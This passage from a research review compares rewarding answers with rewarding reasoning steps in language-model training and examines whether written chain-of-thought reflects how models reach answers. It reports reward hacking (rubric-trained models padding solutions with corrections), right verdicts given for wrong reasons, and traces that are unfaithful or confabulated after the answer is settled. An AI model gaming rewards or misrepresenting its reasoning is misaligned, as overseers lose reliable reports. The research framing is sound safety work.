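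These percentages are averages over two annotators who often disagreed. If a step counts as wrong only when both annotators marked it, the rates are 2.1% for the model trained on answers and 0.5% for the model trained on steps, or about four solutions and one solution. If one annotator is enough, the rates are 22.8% and 7.1%. The model trained on answers has a rate three to four times higher under both counts, but the strict count includes too few solutions to prove much.

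The comparison also changes more than one thing at a time, since the model with 3.8% trace error was trained to imitate human solutions and the one with 12.4% wasn't. The model with 5.5% is more informative. Like the 12.4% model, it was given only five worked examples and no step labels, but its reward in training came from a reward model instead of the answer check. That change alone closed about 80% of the gap between the other two.

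The paper's summary gives 12.4% as the best trace error for any model trained directly on answer correctness, but its results include 3.7% for a model that first imitated human solutions, then trained on answer correctness, and used a reward model to select its solutions. So 12.4% is the best result only for models that began training on answers with almost no human solutions to imitate.

On 913 steps that people had labelled, the predictions of the reward model trained only on answer labels matched the step labels 85% of the time and the answer labels 77% of the time. This surprised the team, which suspects that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the final answer internally.

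Part of this difference would arise with any sensible predictor. If a solution first goes wrong at step 4, its answer label is "incorrect" from step 1, before there is any sign of the error in the text. A reward model that accepts step 1 therefore matches the human label but not the answer label. Uesato and colleagues also warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics.

Models with lower trace error also benefited more from being allowed to decline questions. When the team let the models decline the 30% of questions on which the reward model was least confident, answer errors fell about fivefold for models that had imitated human solutions and about threefold for the model trained on right answers. The team tentatively suggests that a reward model's confidence is more reliable when the steps are mostly sound.

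### 800,000 step labels

Lightman and colleagues instead asked whether step labels help a reward model find right answers. They used the same model to write the solutions throughout and changed only the reward model that chose among them. Their 800,000 step labels, published as PRM800K, cover 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from the MATH collection. To get that many problems, they moved 4,500 of MATH's test problems into the training data and kept 500 for testing.

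The reward model trained on steps picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the 500 problems. It beat the model trained on answers, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On 234 newer exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, it picked the right answer for 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on answers and 61.3% for majority voting.

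This comparison is unfair because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The model trained on answers had about ten times as many, chosen at random, while most of the solutions used to train the other model on steps were wrong ones that an earlier reward model had scored highly. The result also doesn't show whether step labels helped by exposing false positives or by locating errors.

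To separate the two effects, the team ran a second experiment with much smaller models. They used the large step-trained reward model in place of human labellers and labelled the same solutions in three ways:

- The large reward model labels each step.
- The large reward model labels each whole solution as right or wrong.
- The answer check labels each whole solution as right or wrong.

Whole-solution labels from the large reward model can reject a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning, but they don't show where the error is. Any advantage they have over the answer check therefore comes from handling these false positives better, and any further advantage of step labels comes from locating errors. Step labels gave the best results with every amount of data, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem, and whole-solution labels were noticeably better than the answer check.

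Lightman and colleagues consider the second kind of label a fairer way to represent outcome supervision, because they think MATH may exaggerate the problem of false positives, but they leave readers to decide. They score every reward model by the final answers of the solutions it picks. Their results show that step labels help to find right answers, but they didn't measure how many false steps the chosen solutions contained.

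Lightman and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Uesato and colleagues, who found little difference in answer error between the two methods. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the earlier team having fewer than 10,000 step labels. In the smaller experiment, a few step labels did about as well as many answer labels, and step labels outperformed answer labels as the numbers of both grew.

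PRM800K is also good evidence that models can learn from solutions with wrong answers. Although most of its solutions end in a wrong answer, 73% of the labelled steps are correct. An answer check would have given each wrong-answer solution a single negative label. In the smaller experiment, training mostly on convincing wrong solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as training on randomly chosen solutions.

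### What outcomes can reveal in theory

Jia and colleagues prove a guarantee for learning from outcomes that depends on how well the training data cover what the new model will do. They measure coverage by dividing how often each combination of a situation and a step occurs under the new model by how often it occurs in the data. The error bound depends on the largest of these ratios.

Suppose a task has 20 steps, and at each one the new model picks a certain option twice as often as the model that produced the data. The new model is then 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely to produce a complete run of those options. A guarantee that depended on complete runs would need an impractical amount of data. The paper's main technical advance is that its theorem needs coverage only of single situations and steps, where the ratio stays at 2 if earlier choices don't affect later situations.

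It helps less with written reasoning because the last situation and the last step together make up the whole trace, so the ratio is again a million.

The theorem bounds the error in the total reward that a model can expect, but not the error in the reward for each step. Similarly, if two items always appear together on shopping receipts that show only totals, you can work out their combined price but not the price of each. Accurate totals are enough for a developer who wants a model with a high total reward, but someone who wants to know which steps are true needs the reward for each step.

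Jia and colleagues also prove that a developer who wants good outcomes can use a step's advantage as its reward. The advantage is how much the step raises the expected outcome above the average from that point. A false step can have a positive advantage, as "8 are broken" would in the pens trace.

*The Critical Horizon* analyzes how many outcomes are needed to tell whether a particular step is good or bad. Suppose a trace is either on track or off track after each step, and switches between the two with probability *p*. Each later step then preserves at most (1 − 2*p*)² of the signal about an earlier one. If *p* = 0.05, that limit is 81% per step, so at most about 1.5% of the signal is left after 20 steps. Judging a step that far from the end therefore takes at least about 68 times as many outcomes as judging the last one.

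In the general result, η is the largest share of the signal that can survive a step, and Δ² measures how different the situations are after a good and a bad version of the step in question. For a step *k* steps before the end, the number of outcomes needed to keep the total chance of misjudging it below ε is at least

*n* ≥ (1 − ε)² / (η*ᵏ* Δ²)

With a million outcomes and Δ² = 0.1, this makes it possible to judge a step up to about 110 steps before the end if η is 0.9, but only 32 if η is 0.7. Sampling more continuations from the same starting point doesn't help much. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.1, even thousands of continuations give no more information than 10 independent ones.

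The value of η depends on whether later steps repair errors. If they never do and each step has a 2% chance of introducing an error, η is 0.98 and the limit is about 570 steps. Outcomes are therefore most informative about a step when a false step ruins the answer. They become less informative as the model recovers from errors more often, and correct answers are then more likely to contain false steps.

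Both results can hold because they assume different things. Jia and colleagues assume that coverage is good, that the outcome equals the sum of the step rewards, and that the set of candidate reward functions includes the true one. *The Critical Horizon* assumes that part of the signal is lost at every step and that the final result is a success only if every step is correct. According to the paper, Jia and colleagues' theorem does not apply to this setting, because coverage gets exponentially worse as the reasoning gets longer.

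The paper's claim that step labels are necessary beyond this limit is too strong for steps that a model can judge by reading them. The bound applies to what can be learned from outcomes about one step considered alone. A reward model may learn from the last lines of many traces that false multiplications come before wrong answers, and then use this to judge the first line of a new trace. The reward model that Uesato and colleagues trained on answers seems to have learned something like this.

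Even if the conclusion is right, a developer doesn't have to label every step. Each labelled step acts as a new outcome for the steps before it, so labelling steps at intervals is enough. Spacing the labels evenly is best when the signal fades at the same rate throughout.

### Evidence that rewarding answers improves the reasoning

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for training on answers. It analyses GRPO, the training method behind DeepSeek-R1. The model writes a group of solutions to one problem, and each solution gets a reward of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. A solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation σ. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less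 likely.

Let *p* be the share of sound traces, α the chance that a sound trace reaches the right answer, and *g*, as before, the chance that an unsound one does. In a large group, the average advantages are:

- sound traces: (1 − *p*)(α − *g*)/σ
- unsound traces: −*p*(α − *g*)/σ

If α is greater than *g*, the first is positive and the second is negative, so training makes sound traces more common. Wen and colleagues call this condition logical coherence.

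*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has data for a rough test of the condition. The researchers judged every step in 1,000 mathematics solutions by Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and reported results for 997. Of the 212 solutions with no wrong step, 194 reached the right answer, so α is 0.92. The other 785 had at least one wrong step, and 194 of them also reached the right answer, so *g* is 0.25. If all 997 solutions formed one group, the average advantage would be about +1.1 for sound traces and −0.3 for unsound ones.

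So the averages comfortably meet the condition, but half of the right answers came from solutions with a wrong step. Each of these solutions would get an advantage of +1.25, the same as a sound solution with the right answer, so training would reinforce its wrong steps along with the rest.

There are two reasons to treat this calculation with caution. GRPO compares solutions to the same problem, and α could exceed *g* overall but not on every problem. The labels also contain some mistakes. In 18 solutions, every step is labeled correct but the answer is labeled wrong, which can't happen if the problem is well posed, the reference answer is right and the judge makes no errors.

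The theorem would also apply to any other feature that correlates with correct answers. Wen and colleagues use it to explain why traces get longer during training, replacing "correct" and "incorrect" with "long" and "short". Training would reinforce a memorised answer or a lucky shortcut in the same way. Wen and colleagues accept that the condition can fail, for example when a bias from earlier training happens to give the right answer, and that training would then reinforce bad reasoning.

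Their experiments respond to a puzzle about Pass@K, the probability that at least one of *K* solutions has the right answer. Training on answers reliably raises Pass@1, but with enough attempts the original model often catches up with the trained one. Some researchers concluded that training only makes the model repeat good solutions it could already write.

Wen and colleagues think the original model catches up partly through lucky answers. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts a solution only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. If *D* of *G* sampled solutions meet this standard, then

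CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(*G* − *D*, *K*) / C(*G*, *K*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Suppose that 4 of 10 solutions have the right answer and only 1 of those is sound. Then Pass@3 is 0.83, but CoT-Pass@3 is 0.30.

They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version of it that other researchers had trained on answers. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the original model caught up with the trained one on Pass@K but stayed clearly behind on CoT-Pass@K, even with 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is better evidence because the exam took place after the original model's training data ended. The benefit of training was less apparent on two easier collections, where the original model already solved most problems within a few attempts. On a collection with many physics problems, the trained model did no better than the original.

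The team also repeated the training and measured the share of right answers that had correct reasoning. This share rose slowly throughout. After 180 rounds, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial fraction of those solutions still had flawed reasoning.

A small language model judged the reasoning in all of these experiments. The team ran this judge several times on each trace, compared strict and lenient ways of combining its verdicts, and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. They counted reasoning as correct only if it was also complete, so part of the gap may come from the trained model writing out more of its working rather than making fewer false claims.

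### Tasks where rewarding answers made the traces worse

In chess, a program can check many of the claims in a trace. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) first taught two small models to write about candidate moves in a fixed format. The models had to state, for example, whether a move captures a piece, how likely it is to win and how play would continue. The team then trained one copy of each model with a reward for the quality of the chosen move. They trained another copy with the same reward plus one for each claim that matched the rules of chess or the analysis of Stockfish, a strong chess program. The team calls the second method verifiable process supervision.

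| Model and measure | Format training only | Reward for moves | Reward for moves and claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B: finds the best move | 21.2% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| Average error in its stated winning chances | 31.0 points | 45.2 points | 21.8 points |
| Plays the move it rated highest | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B: finds the best move | 21.5% | 54.1% | 54.5% |
| Average error in its stated winning chances | 34.6 points | 73.2 points | 28.6 points |
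| Plays the move it rated highest | 97.8% | 31.2% | 98.5% |

Rewarding only moves made both models play much better but describe the position much less accurately. An average error of 73.2 points is worse than stating a 50% chance for every move, which can never be wrong by more than 50 points. The Llama model also contradicted its own ratings in more than two thirds of positions. Rewarding the claims fixed most of these problems without reducing playing strength.

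Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on GSM8K with a very small model. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0%, but the share of traces whose conclusion matched the final answer fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. The paper's table shows that the share of correct calculations rose slightly, from 63.8% to 65.8%, which contradicts the claim in its abstract that the arithmetic got worse. When the model was also rewarded for correct calculations and consistency, 90.5% of its calculations were correct and its accuracy was 76.3%.

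These tests favoured the models trained on claims, because they measured much the same things as those models' reward. In an independent comparison, three language models rated the chess commentary from 1 to 5. Traces from models trained on claims scored about 3.4 and 3.3, compared with 2.6 and 2.3 for models that chose moves equally well but had learned only from moves. The models trained only on moves had not been trained to use the fixed format, which probably lowered their ratings for clarity.

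Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, looked at whether a model's answer depends on its trace and whether the trace is enough to determine the answer. For the first, they cut the trace off after each token and make the model answer at once. If *pₖ* is the probability of its original answer after *k* of the trace's *T* tokens, then the causal importance of reasoning is

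CIR = (1/*T*) Σ JS(*pₖ*, *p_T*)

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution covers only whether the model gives that answer. A CIR near 0 means that the model was as ready to give its answer before writing the trace as after it.

For their second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), they delete the answer from the trace and show the rest to another model, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if that model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. A low score means the trace is too vague to determine an answer.

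Neither measure tests whether the steps are true. The pens trace would probably get the highest score for sufficiency, because a reader who sees "3 times 12 is 38", "8 are broken" and "38 minus 8" without the question will answer 30, and the correct calculation from the question also gives 30.

Yu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 puzzle and mathematics tasks, rewarding it only for its answers. The traces got worse on 19 of the tasks as measured by CIR and on 17 as measured by SR. Both measures tended to rise on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points.

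They then trained the model to answer the same questions without writing any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended up low, the model did about as well as it had with reasoning, with an average difference of 5 percentage points. On tasks where at least one measure was high, it did 18 points better with reasoning.

This may explain why Wen and colleagues and Kim and colleagues got opposing results. Rewarding answers improves the steps only if good steps make right answers more likely. On AIME problems they usually do, because the answers are hard to guess. But if a model can find a good chess move or rearrange a table of numbers without its trace, true and false steps earn the same reward on average, so nothing in the training keeps the steps true. No one has tested this explanation directly by varying how much a task depends on the trace.

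For eight tasks on which both measures were close to 0, Yu and colleagues had the model imitate 64 traces by a stronger model, with the answers left out, before giving it the same training on answers. Average CIR was then about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR was about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. With more examples, accuracy also rose, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%. Like the human solutions in Uesato and colleagues' experiments, the examples supplied good steps that training on answers could then reinforce.

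### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Reward models can have the same problem when they write out reasons before giving a verdict. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained such models to choose the better of two responses to a user's request. They compared the models' reasons with those people had written for the same choices, and measured rationale consistency, the share of the human reasons that the model also gave.

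In one example, a user asks for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips. Response A exceeds the limit and never names the game. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both correctly choose response B. The explanation from o3 includes three of the four reasons people gave, among them A's length and the missing name, while o3-mini's includes none. That explanation instead cites B's emoji and the claim in B's heading of fewer than 100 characters, without checking the length of either response.

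Rewarding only the verdict lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, while multiplying the verdict reward by a score for the reasons raised it to 0.37. Both methods earned almost the same verdict reward during training, so a developer tracking only that reward would have missed the difference. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% under the first method and fell almost to zero under the second.

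As the models' reasons improved, their verdicts on new material improved too. On two benchmarks for reward models, the average score rose from 76.8% to 82.9% for one model and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a larger one. But the measure of reasons tests only whether they agree with a short list written by people, so a true and relevant reason missing from the list gets no credit. The paper describes right verdicts with poor reasons as "deceptive alignment", but its experiments don't show that the models intended to deceive.

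### Problems with rewarding steps

DeepSeek's team gave up on step rewards for R1 partly because they expected the model to exploit whatever graded its steps. Later experiments give some support to this concern, especially when the grader is a language model.

Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, trained a model to answer questions about images. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy from 49.0% to 53.6%, but the share of questions with both a correct answer and a reasoning trace that supported it only rose from 47.3% to 47.4%. In one trace, the model worked out that X = −11 but then gave the correct answer, 10.

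They then added a reward from a model trained to score individual steps. This did slightly worse than rewarding answers alone, with 46.8% of questions answered correctly and consistently, and accuracy fell back to 49.1%. The step scorer had helped early in training but became less useful as the trained model's outputs changed. In the best method, a language model compared all the solutions to a problem that had the right answer and ranked them by the quality of their reasoning, without scoring individual steps. Solutions near the top received extra reward and those near the bottom had some taken away, which raised the figure to 54.7%.

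Rewarding reasoning without checking the answer can also backfire. When Wang and colleagues rewarded their models only for good reasons, the models began to give verdicts that contradicted those reasons.

Xie and colleagues found another kind of exploitation in models trained with rubrics, which are checklists of good steps and common mistakes for each problem. An existing method adds up the checklist scores and applies the total to the whole solution. Models trained this way learned to earn points by visibly checking and rewriting their work. On the 2025 AIME, 48.1% of their solutions kept repeating such corrections, and many never finished.

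Giving a whole solution one score also mislabels many steps. In the sample by Xie and colleagues, 18.2% of the steps in solutions with right answers were wrong, and 49.9% of the steps in solutions with wrong answers were correct. A single score rewards those wrong steps and penalises those correct ones. The figure for wrong answers, like PRM800K, shows how much usable reasoning is lost when only the answer is checked.

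Xie and colleagues' own method links each item on the checklist to a particular step and applies the score only to the text of that step. It keeps this score separate from the reward for the answer, so a high score from the judge can't raise a model's answer reward. The share of solutions with repeated corrections fell from 48.1% under the older rubric method to 26.5%. The share with a right answer and no wrong step, which they call the "faithful reasoning rate", rose from 34.5% to 46.7%. This rate measures whether the steps are correct, not whether they produced the answer. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 3.6 percentage points over the strongest alternative for one model and 2.8 for a larger one.

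Kim and colleagues use programs to compare claims with fixed values, so persuasive wording cannot affect the grade. This works only for claims that a program can check. In the pens trace, an arithmetic check would reject "3 times 12 is 38" but would miss the error in "8 are broken", which misreads the problem.

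## Whether the written steps produce the answer

Labeling a step true or false doesn't show whether the model used it to reach its answer. A step can be true or false and used or unused, and researchers have found examples of all four combinations.

A written step can be both true and used to produce the answer. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave a small model a list of invented facts linking made-up names. The model had to follow a chain of these facts and write down each name it reached. When the researchers altered the model's internal representation of one of those names, the final answer usually changed to match.

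A step can also be true but unused. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) altered the numbers before a correct check in a mathematics trace. The model did not use the check and gave a wrong answer.

A model can use a false step to produce its answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked five small models whether statements about history contained anachronisms. They then put a mistake that implied the opposite answer into the models' reasoning. Every model switched its answer more than half the time.

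Finally, a model can bypass a false step. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) used a problem that asks for a two-digit number. Putting a 5 in front of the number gives 12 less than nine times the number, so the answer is 64. They inserted a false rule into one trace, that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the correct equation.

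None of these experiments labels the same unaltered steps for both truth and use, so they don't show how common each combination is.

### Changing a step and checking the answer

Two influential papers from 2023 tested whether a model's written steps produce its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues added features to prompts that biased models' answers. The models wrote convincing explanations that didn't mention these features. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues cut the written reasoning short or inserted mistakes, then checked whether the answer changed. Larger models' answers sometimes didn't depend on the written reasoning.

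Most later experiments hold the problem fixed, change part of the trace and have the model answer again. Zhao and colleagues do this for each step by making small random changes to its numbers. They stop the model straight after the step and measure P, the probability that it gives its original answer:

- necessity = P(earlier steps intact, this step intact) − P(earlier steps intact, this step altered)
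- sufficiency = P(earlier steps altered, this step intact) − P(earlier steps altered, this step altered)

The step's score is the average of the two, ignoring minus signs. Both are needed because traces repeat information. Suppose a trace correctly works out that 30 pens are usable, then checks that 30 plus 6 is 36. Altering the check probably won't change the answer, because the earlier lines already give 30. But if someone alters the earlier lines, the model may still get 30 from the check.

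If replacing the written reasoning changes the answer, the model has responded to the new text, but it may not have depended on the old text. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with three dots, answers changed at most 20% of the time in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. On questions about anachronisms, the models rarely needed their own reasoning but often followed a misleading version of it.

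An answer can also change just because the edit disrupted the model. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) guards against this by using tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer from the intermediate result, such as adding up the item scores on a marking rubric. If the model relies on the scores, each edit should lead to one particular new answer. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) adds a placebo, an edit that keeps the meaning and so should not change the answer.

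Even when editing a step changes the answer to the predicted one, the result may overstate how much the model uses its steps. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compared two ways of changing a name that Qwen3-4B had written. Editing the text produced the predicted answer 88% of the time. Replacing the model's internal activations at that point without changing the text, a method called activation patching, did so 77% of the time. The gap was 20 percentage points for chains of two facts and 7 for chains of six. They conclude that text edits give an upper bound on how often a model uses its steps, since it may simply reread the edited text.

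Part of the gap may instead come from the patching method, because even patching the original fact in the prompt, which determines the answer, changed the answer as predicted only 83% of the time. Both methods indicate that most of the steps affected this model's answers. A smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, relied on its steps much less as the chains got longer. Patching changed 68% of its answers on chains of two facts and 30% on chains of six.

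An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may not have used the step, or it may have taken the same information from elsewhere in the trace or worked it out again from the question. It may also have corrected the error.

### Repairing a false step or ignoring it

Von Recum and colleagues tested whether nine models could recover from changes to their reasoning, using 1,157 problems in mathematics, science and logic. They altered each model's own correct traces at one of five points and had the model continue eight times. The seven kinds of alteration included a wrong step, a false fact, random characters, a passage from Wikipedia and a paraphrase of everything written so far. A model passed if at least five of the eight continuations reached the correct answer.

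The models almost always passed, although the smallest did worse than the rest. Two of the strongest stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps separated by some of their own reasoning.

The traces show that at least some of these recoveries were repairs. Expressions of doubt, such as "wait", became much more common straight after an alteration and returned to their usual level within about five sentences. The team also added "Wait" to the reasoning on logic problems. This raised the pass rate by an average of 21 percentage points after an early switch to an unrelated topic, but by less than one point after a wrong step.

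These results probably overstate how well models recover in ordinary use. The team tested only problems that all nine models had already solved, so a model could often redo the work. Another language model wrote the steps that were meant to be wrong, but the example printed in the paper is correct. The step was that putting a 5 in front of the number gives 500 plus the number, which is 12 less than nine times the number. This matches the problem statement, so there was no error to recover from. Other inserted steps may also have been correct.

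The paraphrase lowered accuracy more consistently than the false steps did, even though it kept the content of the reasoning. It also cut the share of sentences expressing doubt from about 15% to 8%, which the team thinks is why accuracy fell. If so, wording such as "wait" helps the model reach the correct answer, but it is neither true nor false, so labeling steps true or false doesn't capture its effect.

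A model can also give the same answer after its written steps are altered because it never relied on them. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, trained versions of a small model to solve equations. One version wrote out the current equation after every operation. Another listed only the operations, such as "subtract 10 from both sides", and was no more accurate than a version that wrote no reasoning.

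The team then replaced some operations with random ones, such as adding 5 to both sides. This doesn't change the solution, but the model has to undo it.

| Chance of replacing each operation | Correct answers, equation written every time | Correct answers, equation never written |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 333 | 473 |
| 30% | 190 | 428 |

The version that wrote out its equations was more accurate when its steps were left alone but did much worse when they were altered, because it tended to carry errors forward. The other version kept more of its accuracy because its answers depended less on its written steps. A test that counts only correct answers after an alteration can't distinguish this weaker dependence from the repairs that von Recum and colleagues observed.

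A model can also correct an error without saying so, continuing as if the correct value had been there all along. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) suggests that unfaithful recoveries like these involve a different process from faithful ones. The experiments varied the size of the error, how strongly the context led the model to expect errors, and how much evidence it gave for the correct value. Changes that made faithful recoveries more common made unfaithful ones less common, and vice versa.

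### Answers settled before the reasoning

If a model has its answer before it starts to write, the steps may be a justification added afterwards. Cox and colleagues tested for this in five models with at most 9 billion parameters, using four tasks that each had two possible answers. They recorded each model's activations just before it began to reason and used them to predict its final answer.

The predictions were measured by AUC, the chance that the method ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was above 0.9 for 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. For logical deduction, the task where writing out the reasoning helped most, it was between 0.69 and 0.88. Writing out the reasoning raised one model's accuracy on that task from 65% to 90%.

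The team then pushed the activations towards the opposite answer while the model wrote. This often changed the answer, and the reasoning changed with it. In one trace, the model first described Lionel Messi correctly, but under this steering wrote that he is a basketball player. In other traces, it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow.

In the Messi example, the false step seems to result from the answer rather than lead to it. Labeling each step for truth would still identify the false step, and labeling for validity would identify the conclusions that didn't follow. But if the early answer had been correct, the model could have justified it with true statements, and neither label would have revealed a problem. One weakness of the experiment is that the team kept intervening throughout the reasoning, so they may have influenced each sentence directly rather than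 through an answer settled in advance.

Much larger models show a similar difference between tasks. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. At each point in a trace, they predicted the final answer from the model's activations and also made the model answer immediately. They had another model read the text so far and judge whether it indicated an answer.

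On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the first two methods could identify the final answer long before the text indicated one. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. The team also measured how differently the text and the activations gained information. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged somewhat behind its activations even on hard questions.

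Stopping the models once their answer could be confidently predicted from their activations cut the text they generated by up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Remarks like "wait" or "aha" appeared almost only in traces where the predicted answer shifted a lot, which suggests they usually reflected real uncertainty.

### Steps written after the answer has stabilised

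In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked at what models write once their answer has stopped changing. They tracked the probability of the correct answer at each step using the logit lens, which converts a model's activations into probabilities for the next word. Across nine models and seven benchmarks, this probability agreed with whether the answer had appeared in the text on 62% of steps. Of the mismatches they detected, 58% were what they call "confabulated steps", in which the model kept writing while the probability hardly moved.

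Some of these steps could be real checks. To test this, the team examined 314 traces containing 1,704 such steps, which made up an average of 31% of the steps in a trace. The favoured answer never changed during these steps, and in 90.1% of them its probability moved by less than 0.001.

The 90.1% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the team had selected these steps for showing little change. Li and colleagues argue that real checks would sometimes have led the model to revise its answer. But a check that led to a revision would have changed the probability, so it probably would not have been in the sample. A check that confirms a correct answer also leaves it unchanged.

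The measure can also miss useful reasoning. In one trace, Qwen2.5-14B used a standard inequality to show that an expression is at least 16, but the probability of the correct answer stayed at 0.00 during that step. It jumped to 1.00 in the next step, when the model wrote that the minimum is 16.

Altering the steps gives better evidence of whether they produce the answer. When Li and colleagues replaced the text of a confabulated step with text from another problem, accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. Replacing a neighbouring step or a random one lowered it by about 2 points. The confabulated steps had less effect on accuracy than the others, but no single step had much.

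The team also cut traces short and had the model answer. Cutting at a confabulated step raised accuracy by 2.8 points compared with cutting one or two steps away. The advantage was about 8 points on two sets of logic puzzles but disappeared on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. On harder calculations, the model may still have been working out the answer when the trace was cut.

Zhao and colleagues found many unused steps in the reasoning of more recent models. On problems from MATH, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's scored 0.005 or less. Another large model kept most of its accuracy when the lowest-scoring half of its steps was deleted, but its accuracy fell quickly when the highest-scoring steps were deleted.

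High-scoring steps are labelled "true thinking", which means that the model used them, not that they are true. A false step that changes the answer can score as high as a true one. Because the test stops the model straight after each step, an early result that becomes important only ten steps later may get a low score.

### Training on traces from the wrong problem

Another way to test whether the content of a trace matters is to train a model on traces unrelated to the problems they accompany. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with a shortest path and a record of how a standard search algorithm had found that path. For some models, they swapped the records so that each maze came with the search from a different maze.

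In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on artificial school mathematics problems where a program can check every step. The follow-up isn't independent, since two of the maze researchers also worked on it, but its results are quite different.

| Traces used in training | Mazes | Mathematics, up to 15 operations | Mathematics, 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
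| From the same problem | 79.9% | 100.0% | 83.3% |
| From a different problem | 83.3% | 81.7% | 16.5% |
| None | 10.0% | 87.6% | 18.0% |

In the mazes, models trained on swapped traces did slightly better than those trained on correct traces and far better than those trained on none, even though they never wrote a valid trace. On one unfamiliar type of maze, they reached 95% accuracy, compared with 62% for models trained on correct traces. Mixing a few swapped traces into the correct ones lowered accuracy, but swapping all of them restored it. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that the traces' consistency matters more than their meaning.

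In mathematics, swapped traces gave worse results than no traces. On problems with more than 15 operations, the maximum in training, the models did little better than always answering 0, which is correct about 15% of the time. Solving longer problems therefore required correct traces, so the maze result doesn't apply to reasoning in general.

Puduppully and colleagues also scrambled the first tenth of the sentences in each training trace. Accuracy hardly changed, although none of the resulting traces passed the checker. They take this as evidence that a trace can be useful without being valid. But most of each trace was still readable, and the checker rejects a whole trace for one bad part. Labels on each step would show how much of the reasoning remained valid after the scrambling.

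Even models trained only on valid traces sometimes reached correct answers through invalid ones. On the hardest problems, this happened in 750 of 2,376 correct answers. None of the 750 traces was invalid because of an arithmetic error. About half used the wrong quantities in a step, and nearly all the rest were in a format the checker couldn't read. A label that covered only arithmetic would have missed the faulty steps.

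Later training can also undo the effect of bad traces. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) first trained a small model on worked examples of school mathematics. Replacing all the examples with corrupted ones lowered its accuracy from 44% to 14%. Many of the corrupted examples also had wrong answers, so false steps weren't the only cause. After reinforcement learning on the original problems, accuracy was about 60% whether or not the first examples had been corrupted.

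The model reached 69% after starting with eight short examples of wrong sums, such as "655 + 115 = 26", and 35% without any examples. Misra and colleagues conclude that the first stage mainly taught the model a format, and that it learned to solve the problems afterwards.

Researchers disagree about what such findings imply for the best current models. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Subbarao Kambhampati, who worked on both the maze and mathematics studies, compares traces to mumbling to jog one's memory. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says the company's model reasons as a human would. All the researchers interviewed accept that negative results from smaller, open models may not apply to the latest commercial ones.

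### An argument for the answer or a report on the model

Part of this disagreement comes from judging a trace either as an argument for the answer or as a report of how the model reached it. As an argument, "36 minus 6 is 30" gives a reader a reason to believe that 30 pens are usable. As a report, it means that the model reached 30 by subtracting 6 from 36. Either can be right when the other is wrong, because the argument is about the pens and the report is about the model.

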